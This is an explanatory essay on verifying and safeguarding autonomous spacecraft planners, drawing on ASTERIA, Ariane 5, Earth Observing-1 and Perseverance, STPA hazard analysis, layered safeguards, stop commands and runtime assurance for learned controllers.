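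The condition about patterns is demanding because the older verification never covered all possible patterns. Cichy, Chien and colleagues, in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, explain that engineers traditionally test flight software on a known set of command sequences. Operators then usually must run each sequence through a detailed ground testbed before sending it up. A planner's exact schedule cannot get that check in advance. The statement "the flight software is verified" therefore leaves out the fresh check on each set of commands, which was an important part of what had kept the spacecraft safe.

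ASTERIA came close to meeting this condition on its first MEXEC flight. The operations team wrote its input sequences as usual, and new tools translated them into task networks. Because MEXEC also had to keep the tasks in order, the flight software received commands much like those it had received before, and most of the old evidence still applied. Less of that evidence would have applied to a later flight that gave MEXEC more freedom.

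ASTERIA did not meet the condition that the flight software stay the same. Its designers had not planned for MEXEC and had left no spare memory for it. Troesch and colleagues describe the changes needed to fit it in. Each change raised a question that earlier tests could not settle.

| Change | Purpose | Question it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller buffers | To free 2 MB of memory for MEXEC | Can the buffers still hold the heaviest load? |
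| Modified sequencer | To send the task network's sequence count to the state database | Does the sequencer still run ordinary sequences as before? |
| New state database | To give the planner and executive the spacecraft's current state | Are the values accurate and recent enough to act on? |
| New wrapper components | To connect MEXEC to commanding, telemetry and fault protection | Can a message arrive late or go missing? |
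| New manager component | To control MEXEC's timing and its dealings with fault protection | Does an order to stop always stop MEXEC? |

Even the change that looks most harmless, shrinking a buffer, can make the software fail a test it had passed. A buffer is a block of memory that holds data until another part of the software is ready for it. If a 4 MB buffer gains 0.1 MB a second whenever data arrive faster than the radio can send them, it fills in 40 seconds. If engineers cut it to 3 MB, it fills in 30. A test with a 35-second backlog would have passed before the change and would fail after it, although the code that handles the data is identical. The old test report is accurate only for the spacecraft with the larger buffer.

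None of the claims in ASTERIA's tree quite covers this failure. MEXEC has corrupted nothing, its execution is safe, and it might not even be running when the data are lost. Standard verification can deal with the problem, mainly through regression testing, which repeats old tests on the new version of the software. But a fuller tree would include a separate claim that the modified flight software still does everything the old version did. That claim matters particularly for the sequencer, because ASTERIA would depend on sequences again as soon as MEXEC stopped.

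Old components can also cause trouble even when they haven't changed. ASTERIA's clock, like any clock, had limited precision, and MEXEC rounded the time down to whole seconds before deciding whether a task was due. Suppose the executive checks once a second for a task due at 12:00:00. If one check happens when the clock reads 11:59:59.998, the time is rounded down to 11:59:59 and the task doesn't start. The next check comes at 12:00:00.998, so the task starts almost a second late.

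Troesch and colleagues saw occasional one-second delays of this sort both in testing and in flight. The delays were harmless because the experiment only required tasks to start at or after their scheduled times, as commands in a sequence did. The clock had been good enough for the old software, but MEXEC's test for whether a task was due relied on an assumption about clock precision that did not hold on this spacecraft. If a task had needed to start within half a second of a given time, the same delay could have caused a failure.

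Earlier verification therefore still applied on ASTERIA, but only to particular components under particular conditions. It remained good evidence that the camera responded properly to its usual commands. The team needed new evidence for the resized buffers and the modified sequencer.

### Ariane 5 and the reuse of working software

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight sequence after software inherited from Ariane 4 failed on a trajectory nobody had tested it for. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the inquiry board Lions chaired.

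The fault lay in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. On Ariane 4, the software that aligned this system before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

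The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. As a simplified example, if the number were proportional to velocity and peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, it would be less than a third of the limit. On Ariane 5 it would reach 50,000 and exceed the limit.

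On the real flight, the conversion failed after about 37 seconds, and the unit shut down as its specification required. The backup unit, which had the same hardware and software, had just failed for the same reason. The main computer then processed diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

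The engineers had identified this hazard. They found seven variables that could cause this kind of failure and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. In the terms of ASTERIA's tree, the engineers had listed the hazard but wrongly dismissed it as implausible. Successful flights on Ariane 4 gave them no reason to reconsider, because its trajectory could not push the value high enough to cause the failure.

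The project also had opportunities to catch the error in tests. Its partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they regarded the real units as already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure, so simulations with the real units could have revealed the error before launch.

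ASTERIA's situation was different. The satellite stayed in the same orbit with the same hardware, and its main mission was over. It could usually fall back on safe mode, whereas Ariane 5 had no time to recover. Although one accident cannot show how often reused software fails, the Ariane 5 accident does show that a flight record, a qualified component and an identical backup can all fail to protect against a change in operating conditions. ASTERIA's team was also changing the software itself, as well as the way it received commands.

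Several of the board's recommendations apply to a planner. It told the project to state every restriction on the use of equipment, to identify the software's assumptions about its input values, and to include trajectory data in test requirements. For a planner, the closest equivalent of a trajectory is the range of command patterns it can produce, so those patterns belong in the test requirements for the flight software. The board also wanted reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of only checking that verification had been done. A reviewer who had asked why the velocity number could not exceed 32,767 might have found that the limit depended on the trajectory.

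### Earth Observing-1 and Perseverance

Earth Observing-1's designers preserved more of the old verification by giving the autonomy software a single, narrow connection to the flight software. A component called the bridge turned messages from the executive into ordinary spacecraft commands. The flight software received these as real-time commands and treated them the same way as those controllers send during a ground pass. Operators could easily switch off this connection to stop the autonomy software from controlling the spacecraft.

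With that design, Cichy and colleagues could rely on the earlier, conventional test plan for the existing flight software. They concentrated their testing on the models that the planner, CASPER, and the executive, SCL, used to predict and control the spacecraft. Both programs were already mature, and most of the new work had gone into adapting the models to this satellite.

A planner can still combine familiar commands in new and dangerous ways. Earth Observing-1's Hyperion instrument had to be turned off within 19 minutes to keep it from overheating. The commands to turn it on and off are each valid, so checking them separately will not show whether they are too far apart. Ground staff had recorded limits like this in procedures and spreadsheets, and the autonomy team had to add them to the models. Fault protection would shut down an instrument that stayed on too long, but the team did not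 want to rely on that.

Earth Observing-1's argument therefore depended mainly on the claim that the models included every limit that operators had been respecting. To test this completeness premise, the team gave CASPER old requests for science observations and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands were in a different order, the model might lack a constraint that the operators had known about. The team corrected the models and repeated the comparison until the results agreed. The method could still miss a limit that was not relevant to any of the old requests.

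Perseverance's planner connects to much more of the vehicle. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list its interfaces with the software for sequences, waking and shutdown, heating, battery estimates, communication windows and fault protection, and call these subsystems critical to the rover's health and safety. They judged that the scenario tests used for Earth Observing-1 would not be enough on their own, because the rover is more complex, Mars is more variable than orbit, and a drive is harder to predict than a satellite observation. Their team spent most of its effort testing individual capabilities.

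The rover's engineers kept some of the older approach. When the planner requests sleep, the request goes to the same software that handles sleep requests from the ground, and the same check ensures that sleep will not interrupt a communication window. Gaines describes this as part of a deliberate effort to restrict how the planner interacts with the system. Evidence that the check works for ground requests is therefore useful for the planner too, as long as the planner's requests don't arrive in combinations the check wasn't designed to handle.

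Heating was more difficult. The amount of heating a motor needs varies with the time of day, and neighboring activities can share the heat. If heating continues while the rover sleeps, control passes between the main computer and a separate electronic unit. If heating stops early, it is uncertain how much heat has reached the motor. Parjan and Gaines report that testing before the planner's first release uncovered 57 anomalies, including several critical ones in heating management. They do not classify all 57 as planner errors or interaction errors, but the heating problems support the ASTERIA team's decision to look hardest at the interfaces between new and old software.

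The planner can also affect other software without sending a command, so an analysis that looked only at commands could miss this kind of hazard. It shares a processor with about 90 software tasks. If its priority is too high, it could delay important tasks while it calculates a schedule, and if its priority is too low, scheduling could take so long that the planner would lose much of the time it was meant to save. Gaines and his colleagues chose a middle priority and limited replanning to significant events, such as an activity failing or finishing very early. Memory was a far smaller concern than on ASTERIA, since the planner uses 4 MB, less than 1% of what is available.

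Perseverance's earlier operations gave the test team about 500 sols of real plans and measurements, which helped greatly. But those operations used the old scheme, with its cautious predictions, and the planner saves energy partly by using predictions closer to expected conditions. The earlier record of warm motors is therefore evidence that heating works with a large margin. With less margin, the rover has to measure the actual temperature and extend the heating when a motor is colder than predicted, and the planner's team needed new evidence that it would do this.

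## Finding the unsafe interactions

Perseverance's testers found the heating problems by running the software. On ASTERIA, Smith and colleagues searched for unsafe interactions on paper, using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to support the assurance case's claim that the team had identified every plausible hazard. Leveson, who created STPA, objects to assurance cases.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

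NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensitive sensors in the legs signaled touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the software engineers had decided to start the software early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

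The legs, the sensors and the software all worked as designed, so an investigator looking for a broken part would not find one.

Engineers have traditionally identified hazards by looking for failures. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work down through the combinations of component faults that could cause it. In failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), they start with the components, list how each can fail and trace the effects upward. Both methods usually involve probabilities. If a heater fails on one flight in a thousand and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail on about one flight in a million.

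Fault trees combine the probabilities of component failures. Software doesn't wear out or break at random, so analysts usually leave it out of them, as Rising and Leveson (2018) note in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*. An analyst of the Mars Polar Lander could have given probabilities for a dead sensor and a stuck engine valve, and the tree would still have lacked the combination of sensor and software behavior that destroyed the lander. Someone who defined failure broadly might have listed "signals touchdown in flight" as a sensor failure, but an analyst who compared the sensor with its own specification would have had no reason to.

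Rising and Leveson also criticize the preliminary reviews that come before these analyses. Reviewers rely on accidents and lessons from similar systems. They have often wrongly dismissed hazards on real projects as marginal or extremely unlikely. A team adding a spacecraft's first planner has few similar systems to learn from.

### How STPA works

In the example of the imaginary satellite with the overheating radio, a planner now chooses when to transmit. Analysts using STPA begin by listing losses, outcomes that the mission's stakeholders would find unacceptable. Here they might list losing the satellite and losing its data.

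The analysts next list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, the satellite becoming too hot for its equipment is a hazard, while a broken temperature sensor is only one possible cause of it. Starting from that cause could make the analysts overlook others. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to spot in a long list.

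The analysts then draw a control diagram. Each controller goes above whatever it controls, and arrows point down for commands and up for feedback. On this satellite, the operators would be at the top, followed by the planner, the executive, the flight software and the radio. Every controller has a process model, which is its stored picture of the thing it controls. MEXEC's timelines are a process model, and so is an operator's idea of what the spacecraft is doing.

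A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still send a dangerous command if its process model is wrong. Thomas (2024) presents the Mars Polar Lander accident this way. False feedback changed the computer's process model to "on the ground", and the computer sent a command that would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

With the diagram finished, the analysts take each command and look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which this can happen:

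| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planner starts no transmission during a ground pass | The satellite cannot deliver its data |
| Wrong in the circumstances | The planner starts a transmission while the radio is still warm from the last one | The satellite overheats |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner starts a transmission before the antenna points at Earth | The satellite cannot deliver its data |
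| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner lets a transmission run for 15 minutes | The satellite overheats |

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard because it is wrong, missing or mistimed, or because it lasts too long or not long enough. Analysts have to state when each command is unsafe, because one such as "starts a transmission" is harmless in most circumstances. They also include commands that an existing safeguard should stop, since the safeguard might not work.

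Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the examples in each. An analyst could fill in the second row with "transmits while the antenna points at the wrong station" and never consider that the radio might be warm.

For each unsafe control action, the analysts work backward to the scenarios that could cause it. The planner's rules might be wrong because nobody allowed for cooling time. Its process model might be wrong because a temperature reading is inaccurate, late or missing, or because the software misinterprets a correct one. The analysts also look for scenarios in which the planner sends the right command but something goes wrong afterward.

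An analysis that considers only unsafe commands can miss a large share of the problems. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, list 21 ways a control loop can go wrong. At the Aerospace Corporation, they applied STPA to software that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers. They found 69 scenarios that led to unsafe control actions and 86, more than half the total, with other causes, such as a correct command that nobody carried out properly.

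The analysts turn their findings into constraints, often by reversing the wording of the unsafe control action. For the warm radio, this gives the same limit as before, 40 °C at the start of each transmission. The scenarios help them work out how to enforce the limit. To apply it, the planner needs a recent temperature reading, which the satellite might not yet provide.

### Six meetings on ASTERIA

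Smith and colleagues met with the developers six times, from 28 November 2018 to 28 February 2019, about six months before MEXEC flew. They spent the first two meetings mainly on the control diagram. By the end of the second December meeting they had most of the scenarios, and in January they finished the scenarios and started on the constraints. In February they went through the whole table with the developers and identified ways to meet each constraint. Between meetings, the research team studied the software and prepared the next part of the analysis.

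Their diagram had four command links:

- from the operator to the planner
- from the planner to the controller, whose place in the chain matches that of MEXEC's executive
- from the controller to the sequence adapter
- from the sequence adapter to the flight software

The flight software had two feedback links, one to the state database and the other back to the sequence adapter. For each action along these links, the team asked whether it could be wrong or missing, or could start or end too early or too late. They analyzed 26 potential interactions, 14 of them on a single link.

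Smith and colleagues have published one row of the resulting table. In that row, the unsafe control action is an operator's unsafe task network, and the scenario is that the operator "specifies a task net with an unsafe execution". The constraint is to check the network for unsafe execution paths before sending it to the spacecraft.

This row concerns a human mistake that the planner could execute as written. An operator can check a simple sequence by reading it from top to bottom, but a task network can run in many different ways. Suppose it contains two ten-minute transmissions, due at 12:00 and 13:00, and the first may wait up to 45 minutes for the data recorder. The radio usually has time to cool between them. But if the first transmission waits the full 45 minutes, it ends at 12:55, and the second starts five minutes later while the radio is still warm.

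The constraint is easy to write but hard to satisfy. Ten tasks that can each succeed or fail produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to check, even before considering different start times. ASTERIA's team avoided most of this difficulty on the first flight by requiring the tasks to run in a strict order.

Smith and colleagues report that, for that flight, the analysis confirmed the existing safeguards against known hazards and identified one safeguard that needed particular care in its implementation. The new hazards they describe involved features the team was not yet using, so the analysis did more to check the developers' work than to uncover immediate dangers. The results are still useful evidence for an assurance case, but they are not fully independent, because the developers helped correct the model used in the analysis.

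### The early completion signal

ASTERIA's flight software replied "complete" while a sequence was still running. This caused trouble only when the task's inferred duration was also too short, because the executive waits for both the reply and the end of the planned duration. Troesch and colleagues describe the problem in enough detail to analyze it with STPA.

Suppose sequence A has an inferred duration of 60 seconds. It starts at 12:00:00, and the reply arrives one second later. If A really takes 55 seconds, it finishes before the next task starts, and nobody notices a problem. If A takes 90 seconds, the executive can start sequence B at 12:01:00, and for the next 30 seconds both sequences command the satellite. One might turn the telescope while the other is taking an image.

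The table below is a reconstruction that shows how analysts could record this problem. It does not reproduce any of the 25 unpublished rows from the ASTERIA analysis.

| Step | Reconstructed entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The satellite loses an observation |
| Hazard | The satellite carries out two sets of commands at once that should not overlap |
| Command and feedback | The executive commands a sequence to run, and the flight software replies "complete" |
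| Unsafe control action | The executive starts the next sequence too early, while the previous one is still running |
| Scenario | The reply confirms only that the command went out, the inferred duration is too short, and the executive treats the sequence as finished |
| Constraint | The executive must not start a task while a sequence is running |

The constraint matches the developers' fix. MEXEC's task counter could not enforce it because the counter went up at the early reply. The developers therefore added a separate timeline to track whether a sequence was running.

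This fix depends on a new piece of feedback, which analysts would have to examine too. Owens, Stringfellow Herring and colleagues (2008), in *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission*, used STPA to design an antenna system for a hypothetical spacecraft. Their list of feedback problems includes signals that designers leave out, communication faults, delays and sensors that work badly. If ASTERIA's "sequence running" value updated late, the next task could still start too soon. If the value stayed at "running" after a sequence ended, no further task could start.

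The reconstruction is easy to write once the problem is known, so it cannot establish that STPA would have found it. The developers saw the problem in testbed runs, and whether the hazard table also listed it is not public.

STPA would very probably have led the team to the unsafe control action. One of its standard questions is whether an action could start too early, and the most obvious way for a sequence to do that is to start while the previous one is still running. The cause would have been harder to find, because someone would have had to ask what "complete" meant and get the right answer.

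Leveson and Thomas do tell analysts to look for feedback that is correct but misleading, such as sensors reporting zero wheel speed while an aircraft is still moving on locked wheels. But an analyst who saw an arrow labelled "sequence complete" could reasonably have believed the label. The developers who checked the team's model may not have known about the early reply either.

The constraint that no task may start while a sequence is running would have been valuable even if nobody had found the cause. Nothing enforced it at that point, and once the team had written it down, they would have had to ask how it was enforced.

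A testbed run can expose the early reply even if no one suspects it, but only if a sequence runs longer than its inferred duration. Troesch and colleagues say the inferred durations were correct in most cases, so a short series of tests might have passed. Testers who had the STPA scenario would have known to make a sequence run long.

### Expert review on Earth Observing-1

The Earth Observing-1 team held a safety review with specialists in areas such as guidance, power, the data recorder and the Hyperion instrument. The specialists studied a description of the autonomy software and the commands it would send, then listed the hazards to the spacecraft's health (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005, *Safe Agents in Space*). Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, reports that the review covered more than 80 ways in which incorrect operation could harm the spacecraft.

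The published hazards include an instrument overheating because it stays on too long and an instrument being exposed to the Sun. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in the software and the operating procedures.

The team also consulted fault protection's list of monitors while building the planner's models, reasoning that acceptable operations should not trigger any of them. Each monitor marks a danger that an earlier engineer thought worth detecting, so the list gave the team a ready-made set of limits. The team used the hazard review to develop tests as well. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues), written before the flight, describes test cases then under development for the fault scenarios in the team's safety document.

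A specialist can point out dangers that a control diagram leaves out. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that these diagrams do not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. If a radio warms the camera next to it, the diagram may have no arrow between them because they exchange no commands or feedback, but a thermal engineer would probably think of the problem.

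A review organized by subsystem is worse at finding hazards that arise between subsystems. The early completion signal would have been easy to miss in such a review, because the hazard depended on both the flight software's reply and MEXEC's inferred durations. An expert on the flight software might have known what "complete" meant but had no reason to mention it, since it had caused no trouble under ordinary sequences.

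Chien writes that most of the anomalies on Earth Observing-1 were systems engineering issues that showed up in the software, and few were basic coding errors such as bad memory allocation. That supports looking closely at how components fit together, but we can't infer from it how many hazards the specialists missed, because many anomalies pose no danger to the spacecraft.

Reviews of this kind also take a great deal of skilled labor, and Chien argues that they do not scale well as autonomous systems become more complex. ASTERIA's analysis took only six hours of meetings, but the research team also worked between meetings, and ASTERIA was a small satellite with a limited experiment. The totals of 80 and 26 do not show which search was more thorough, because Earth Observing-1's specialists counted ways to harm a spacecraft, while ASTERIA's analysts counted interactions, and a single interaction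 can do several kinds of harm.

### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and FMECA, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the other methods found and many more, often involving software. They also say it took much less time and effort.

Both authors have an interest in the method's success, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details of the comparisons. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, because some of the extra scenarios might be impossible or repeat one another, and nobody has a complete list of real hazards to check them against.

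Some of the comparisons did have a known answer. Analysts studied a system that had suffered an accident they had not heard about, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is better evidence, but the choice of accidents favors STPA. Many systems go through a traditional analysis before they enter service, so the accidents that still occur tend to be the ones that traditional analysis misses. A fairer test would include hazards that engineers had found with fault trees and removed before an accident.

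STPA's users have also had trouble knowing when an analysis is finished. Owens and colleagues relied on engineering judgment to decide when a design was "safe and complete enough". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps and partly because new practitioners may get stuck. FMECA has some advantage here when analysts apply it to a system's functions early in the design. Rising and Leveson grant that analysts can then break each function into smaller ones and check for completeness at every level, but they say projects often skip this work or do it too late.

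A more orderly procedure will not help if the analysts leave something important out of the diagram. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled the car if it moved while the engine was off. On Washington State ferries, the boat's movement set off the devices, and the cars could not drive ashore. An analyst who had drawn only the car, the driver and a thief would have found nothing wrong with the design. On Perseverance, it would be similarly easy to leave out the processor that the planner shares with other software.

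In its software engineering handbook, NASA accepts fault trees and failure-mode analysis for software but recommends using a collection of analyses. A small team could do this without much expense. After using STPA on the links between components, the team could show the results to a specialist in each subsystem and ask what the STPA diagram leaves out. The flight software developers could also explain exactly what each reply to the planner means.

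## Safeguards that check or stop the planner

Any search for hazards may miss some, so engineers also put safeguards between the planner and the hardware. If the executive or the flight software stops a dangerous command, the mission may lose an observation but not the spacecraft. A team that can show that these safeguards work has less to prove about the planner itself. This argument is valid only if the safeguards still work in the situations that cause the planner to make mistakes.

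### Four layers on Earth Observing-1

For each hazard that Earth Observing-1's specialists had listed, the team looked for safeguards at four levels: ground operations, the planner (CASPER), the executive (SCL) and the flight software. Tran and colleagues write that the team built every safeguard it could manage with reasonable effort and scheduled it for testing. They give two hazards as examples:

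| Layer | Instruments left on too long | Instruments exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Check that a command to turn off follows each command to turn on, within the time limit | Check which way the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule the "on" and "off" commands as a pair, within the limit | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed |
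| Executive | Time how long the instrument has been on, and turn it off if it passes the limit | Refuse to start a turn while a cover is open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun |

CASPER planned tens of minutes or more ahead and predicted how the satellite's state would change. SCL reacted within seconds and had more detailed information about the current state, but it generally made no predictions. Before sending a command, SCL checked that the satellite was in the required state. Afterward, it checked that the command had arrived and, later, that the command had worked. Fault protection in the flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could put the satellite in safe mode.

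Suppose CASPER turns on the Hyperion instrument, which has a 19-minute limit, and a planning error leaves out the command to turn it off. SCL's timer should catch the omission at 19 minutes. If SCL has crashed, Hyperion keeps warming until it reaches the temperature limit at which fault protection shuts it down. The operators' check would come earliest, but they can apply it only to commands they see in advance, which excludes any observation the satellite adds between contacts.

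Operators could also cut off the autonomy software at the bridge, its only gateway to the flight software. They could use the bridge to block commands or to shut down some or all of the autonomy software, and telemetry showed whether the command path was open.

Operators can easily close a single gateway, but only while they are in contact with the spacecraft. According to Cichy and colleagues, a typical satellite in low orbit has eight ten-minute contacts a day. If these are evenly spaced, the gap between them is (1,440 − 80) ÷ 8 = 170 minutes, about nine times Hyperion's limit. Operators could therefore close the gateway to end an experiment that was going badly over hours or days, but they could rarely do so in time to save an overheating instrument.

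Closing the gateway at the wrong moment could cause the overheating. If operators closed it just after CASPER had turned Hyperion on, the bridge would also block the command to turn Hyperion off, whether that command came from CASPER's plan or SCL's timer. Fault protection would be the only automatic safeguard left. Before closing the gateway, operators would need to check what was running or be ready to turn it off themselves.

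### Mistakes that several layers share

Four layers sound very safe if one multiplies their failure rates. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous command in 100. If the misses are independent, the fraction that gets past all four is:

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses come from a mistake that all four share, such as a wrong number in a document that everyone used. The shared mistake lets through 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the dangerous commands. Each layer also misses another 0.009 independently, so the total is about:

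0.001 + 0.009⁴ ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

That is 100,000 times worse. A fifth layer with the same mistake would barely change the result. If one of the four layers did not share the mistake, the figure would fall to about 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, even if that layer also missed one command in 100. These rates are invented, but they show why a team should work on making one layer different rather than adding another similar one.

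Some of Earth Observing-1's layers were similar by design. Cichy and colleagues describe how the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which kept the two programs consistent. If the model required the data recorder to be in record mode before a calibration, the generated script checked the recorder's mode just before the calibration began. If the recorder had failed to switch to record mode, contrary to CASPER's prediction, SCL would detect the failure and hold the command.

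A check generated from the planner's model can't catch a wrong requirement in that model, because it contains the same requirement. In the example that Cichy and colleagues print, the text and code comments say that Hyperion's cover must be open for the calibration, but the planner's model and the script generated from it both require the cover to be "closed". This may be only a slip in the paper, which reports no trouble from it in flight. If the model aboard had contained such an error, SCL would have approved the calibration with the cover closed.

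Three of the four layers, the operators, CASPER and SCL, also relied on the same 19-minute limit, which came from the mission's operating procedures. If Hyperion sometimes heated faster than the procedures assumed, all three checks could pass while it overheated. Fault protection measured the temperature, so a wrong time limit would not affect it. It was probably the most independent of the four layers for this hazard, but the team acknowledged that it was "not foolproof".

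CASPER and SCL also shared data, because CASPER tracked the satellite's state through SCL's database. On 1 April 2004, a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL treat an image-processing step as failed. CASPER had already committed the next task, analyzing the image, and could not withdraw it, but SCL blocked it from starting. CASPER then removed a second analysis, due an hour later, from the schedule.

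SCL did stop a task that CASPER could not, and Tran and colleagues present this as a success for the layered design. But the image processing had worked, and both programs had acted on the same false record of failure. If the record had falsely shown success, both would have let the analysis go ahead.

They suggest checking more than one reading. Hyperion's cover, for instance, had one sensor value for whether it was open or closed and another for how far it had opened. Software that compared the two would be less likely to rely on a false reading.

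Shared models are especially suspect because wrong models were the most common cause of anomalies on Earth Observing-1. In July 2004, SCL failed to start a downlink because its model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the right level before the transceiver was switched on. Those readings were meaningless until it was on. The tests had passed because the testbed had no transceiver and always simulated power-on readings. Operators started the downlink by hand, and a correct rule in the same model had kept SCL from erasing the images before they reached the ground.

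A safeguard can therefore itself fail, and the usual repair weakens it. The team fixed the downlink problem by deleting the constraint, which was reasonable because the constraint was wrong, but each deletion requires checking that nothing else relied on the deleted constraint. The team also had a safety monitor that was independent of both models, though they used it for testing on the ground.

### ASTERIA's stop command

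ASTERIA's team chose a much simpler response for MEXEC's first flight. MEXEC would clear all its outstanding tasks and stop if anything triggered fault protection, if the planner could not schedule a task, or if any part of planning or execution was not normal. Troesch and colleagues treated any irregularity as a reason to stop because the tasks were supposed to run one after another without incident.

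Under this rule, the team had to show only that MEXEC would detect trouble and stop, not that it could recover well from every kind of trouble. Their case therefore depended heavily on the stop command, which either the ground or fault protection could send.

Starting MEXEC only required loading a task network and, if that succeeded, starting the planner and the executive. Stopping it was harder because the two ran separately. The team had to allow for the executive restarting a stopped planner and for the planner being too busy to respond promptly.

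A shutdown that waits for the planner to respond needs a deadline, because a stuck planner could otherwise hold it up forever. But the planner may finish after the deadline. If the component in charge of the shutdown waits ten seconds and then declares MEXEC stopped, a planner that finishes its calculation after 12 seconds could try to hand new tasks to an executive that is supposed to be idle. A reliable stop command therefore has to make late results harmless as well as ask each component to stop. Troesch and colleagues report that handling such timing risks took careful design and some verification work.

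Clearing the tasks also does not undo what they have already started. Many of MEXEC's tasks launched sequences, which the sequencer ran. The cleared tasks might include the command to switch something off, the same problem as closing Earth Observing-1's gateway too early. Before relying on a stop command, a team should check what state the spacecraft would be in if the command arrived after each task.

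### When stopping costs more than continuing

Stopping makes sense when the expected loss from continuing is larger. Let *S* be the cost of stopping, *L* the cost of losing the satellite, and *p* the chance that continuing will lose it. Stopping is the better choice on average when:

*p* × *L* > *S*

If a stop loses one day of observations and the satellite has 90 useful days left, the break-even point is *p* = 1/90, or just over 1%. Few engineers could estimate *p* that precisely for an unexplained irregularity, so stopping is a sensible default when it loses so little observing time.

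Stopping MEXEC had little downside on its first ASTERIA flight because the main mission was over, the tasks copied what command sequences already did, and operators could go back to those sequences. Stopping MEXEC alone was also less disruptive than safe mode followed by a reset.

The same rule would be a nuisance on a flight with more irregularities. Suppose each task has an independent 1% chance of a harmless irregularity. A network of 100 tasks, the most that MEXEC could hold on ASTERIA, would finish only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. The team changed the response for its second experiment because it expected some tasks to fail. During a landing, stopping the plan before touchdown could crash the spacecraft.

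Earth Observing-1 responded to problems more gradually. SCL could delay a command until the satellite was ready, or retry it. CASPER could drop low-priority work. Fault protection stepped in only if the satellite reached a dangerous state. Responding in steps saves observations that a complete stop would lose, but each kind of recovery adds another behavior that can go wrong.

On 31 January 2005, CASPER deleted the next scheduled contact to resolve a conflict in its plan. Operators had switched on the transceiver during an unscheduled contact. The plan for the next contact also included switching it on, and CASPER's model did not allow this when the transceiver was already on. The operators later switched it off, which removed the conflict, but CASPER did not restore the contact because of the risk of adding it too close to its start time. The satellite was in no danger, but operators use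 the gateway during contacts, so the deletion took away one of their chances to intervene.

### Runtime assurance for learned controllers

People wrote the models in CASPER and MEXEC, so reviewers can read them and look for missing limits. A neural network that has learned to steer a satellite contains no readable list of limits to check. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the software repeatedly tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The trained network can work well in familiar conditions but behave unpredictably in new ones.

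Runtime assurance adds a separate onboard check that blocks, changes or replaces an autonomous system's commands when they would break a safety limit. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that verification methods have trailed new kinds of controller by years or even decades, and that a separate check could let engineers use the new controllers sooner.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year U.S. Air Force program that paired learned controllers with runtime assurance. In the program's hypothetical mission, small satellites would fly close to another spacecraft and inspect it. Hobbs and colleagues call safe mode a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. They wanted a less disruptive form that would correct an unsafe command and let the satellite keep working.

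Two safeguard designs are common. A switching design predicts where the controller's command would take the satellite and switches to a simpler, verified backup if the path would leave the safe region. A filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the satellite within its limits.

Suppose a sensor must stay at least 45° from the Sun, and a simplified filter limits its turn toward the Sun each second to a tenth of the remaining margin. At 65° from the Sun, the margin is 20°, so the filter allows up to 2° per second. If the network commands 1° per second, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 50°, the margin is only 5° and the filter allows 0.5° per second, so it halves the same command. At 45°, it allows no further turn toward the Sun.

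In the mathematical version, engineers write each limit as a function *h* that is zero or positive when the satellite is safe. In the example, *h* is the angle minus 45°. The filter then looks for the command closest to the network's request that satisfies this condition for every limit:

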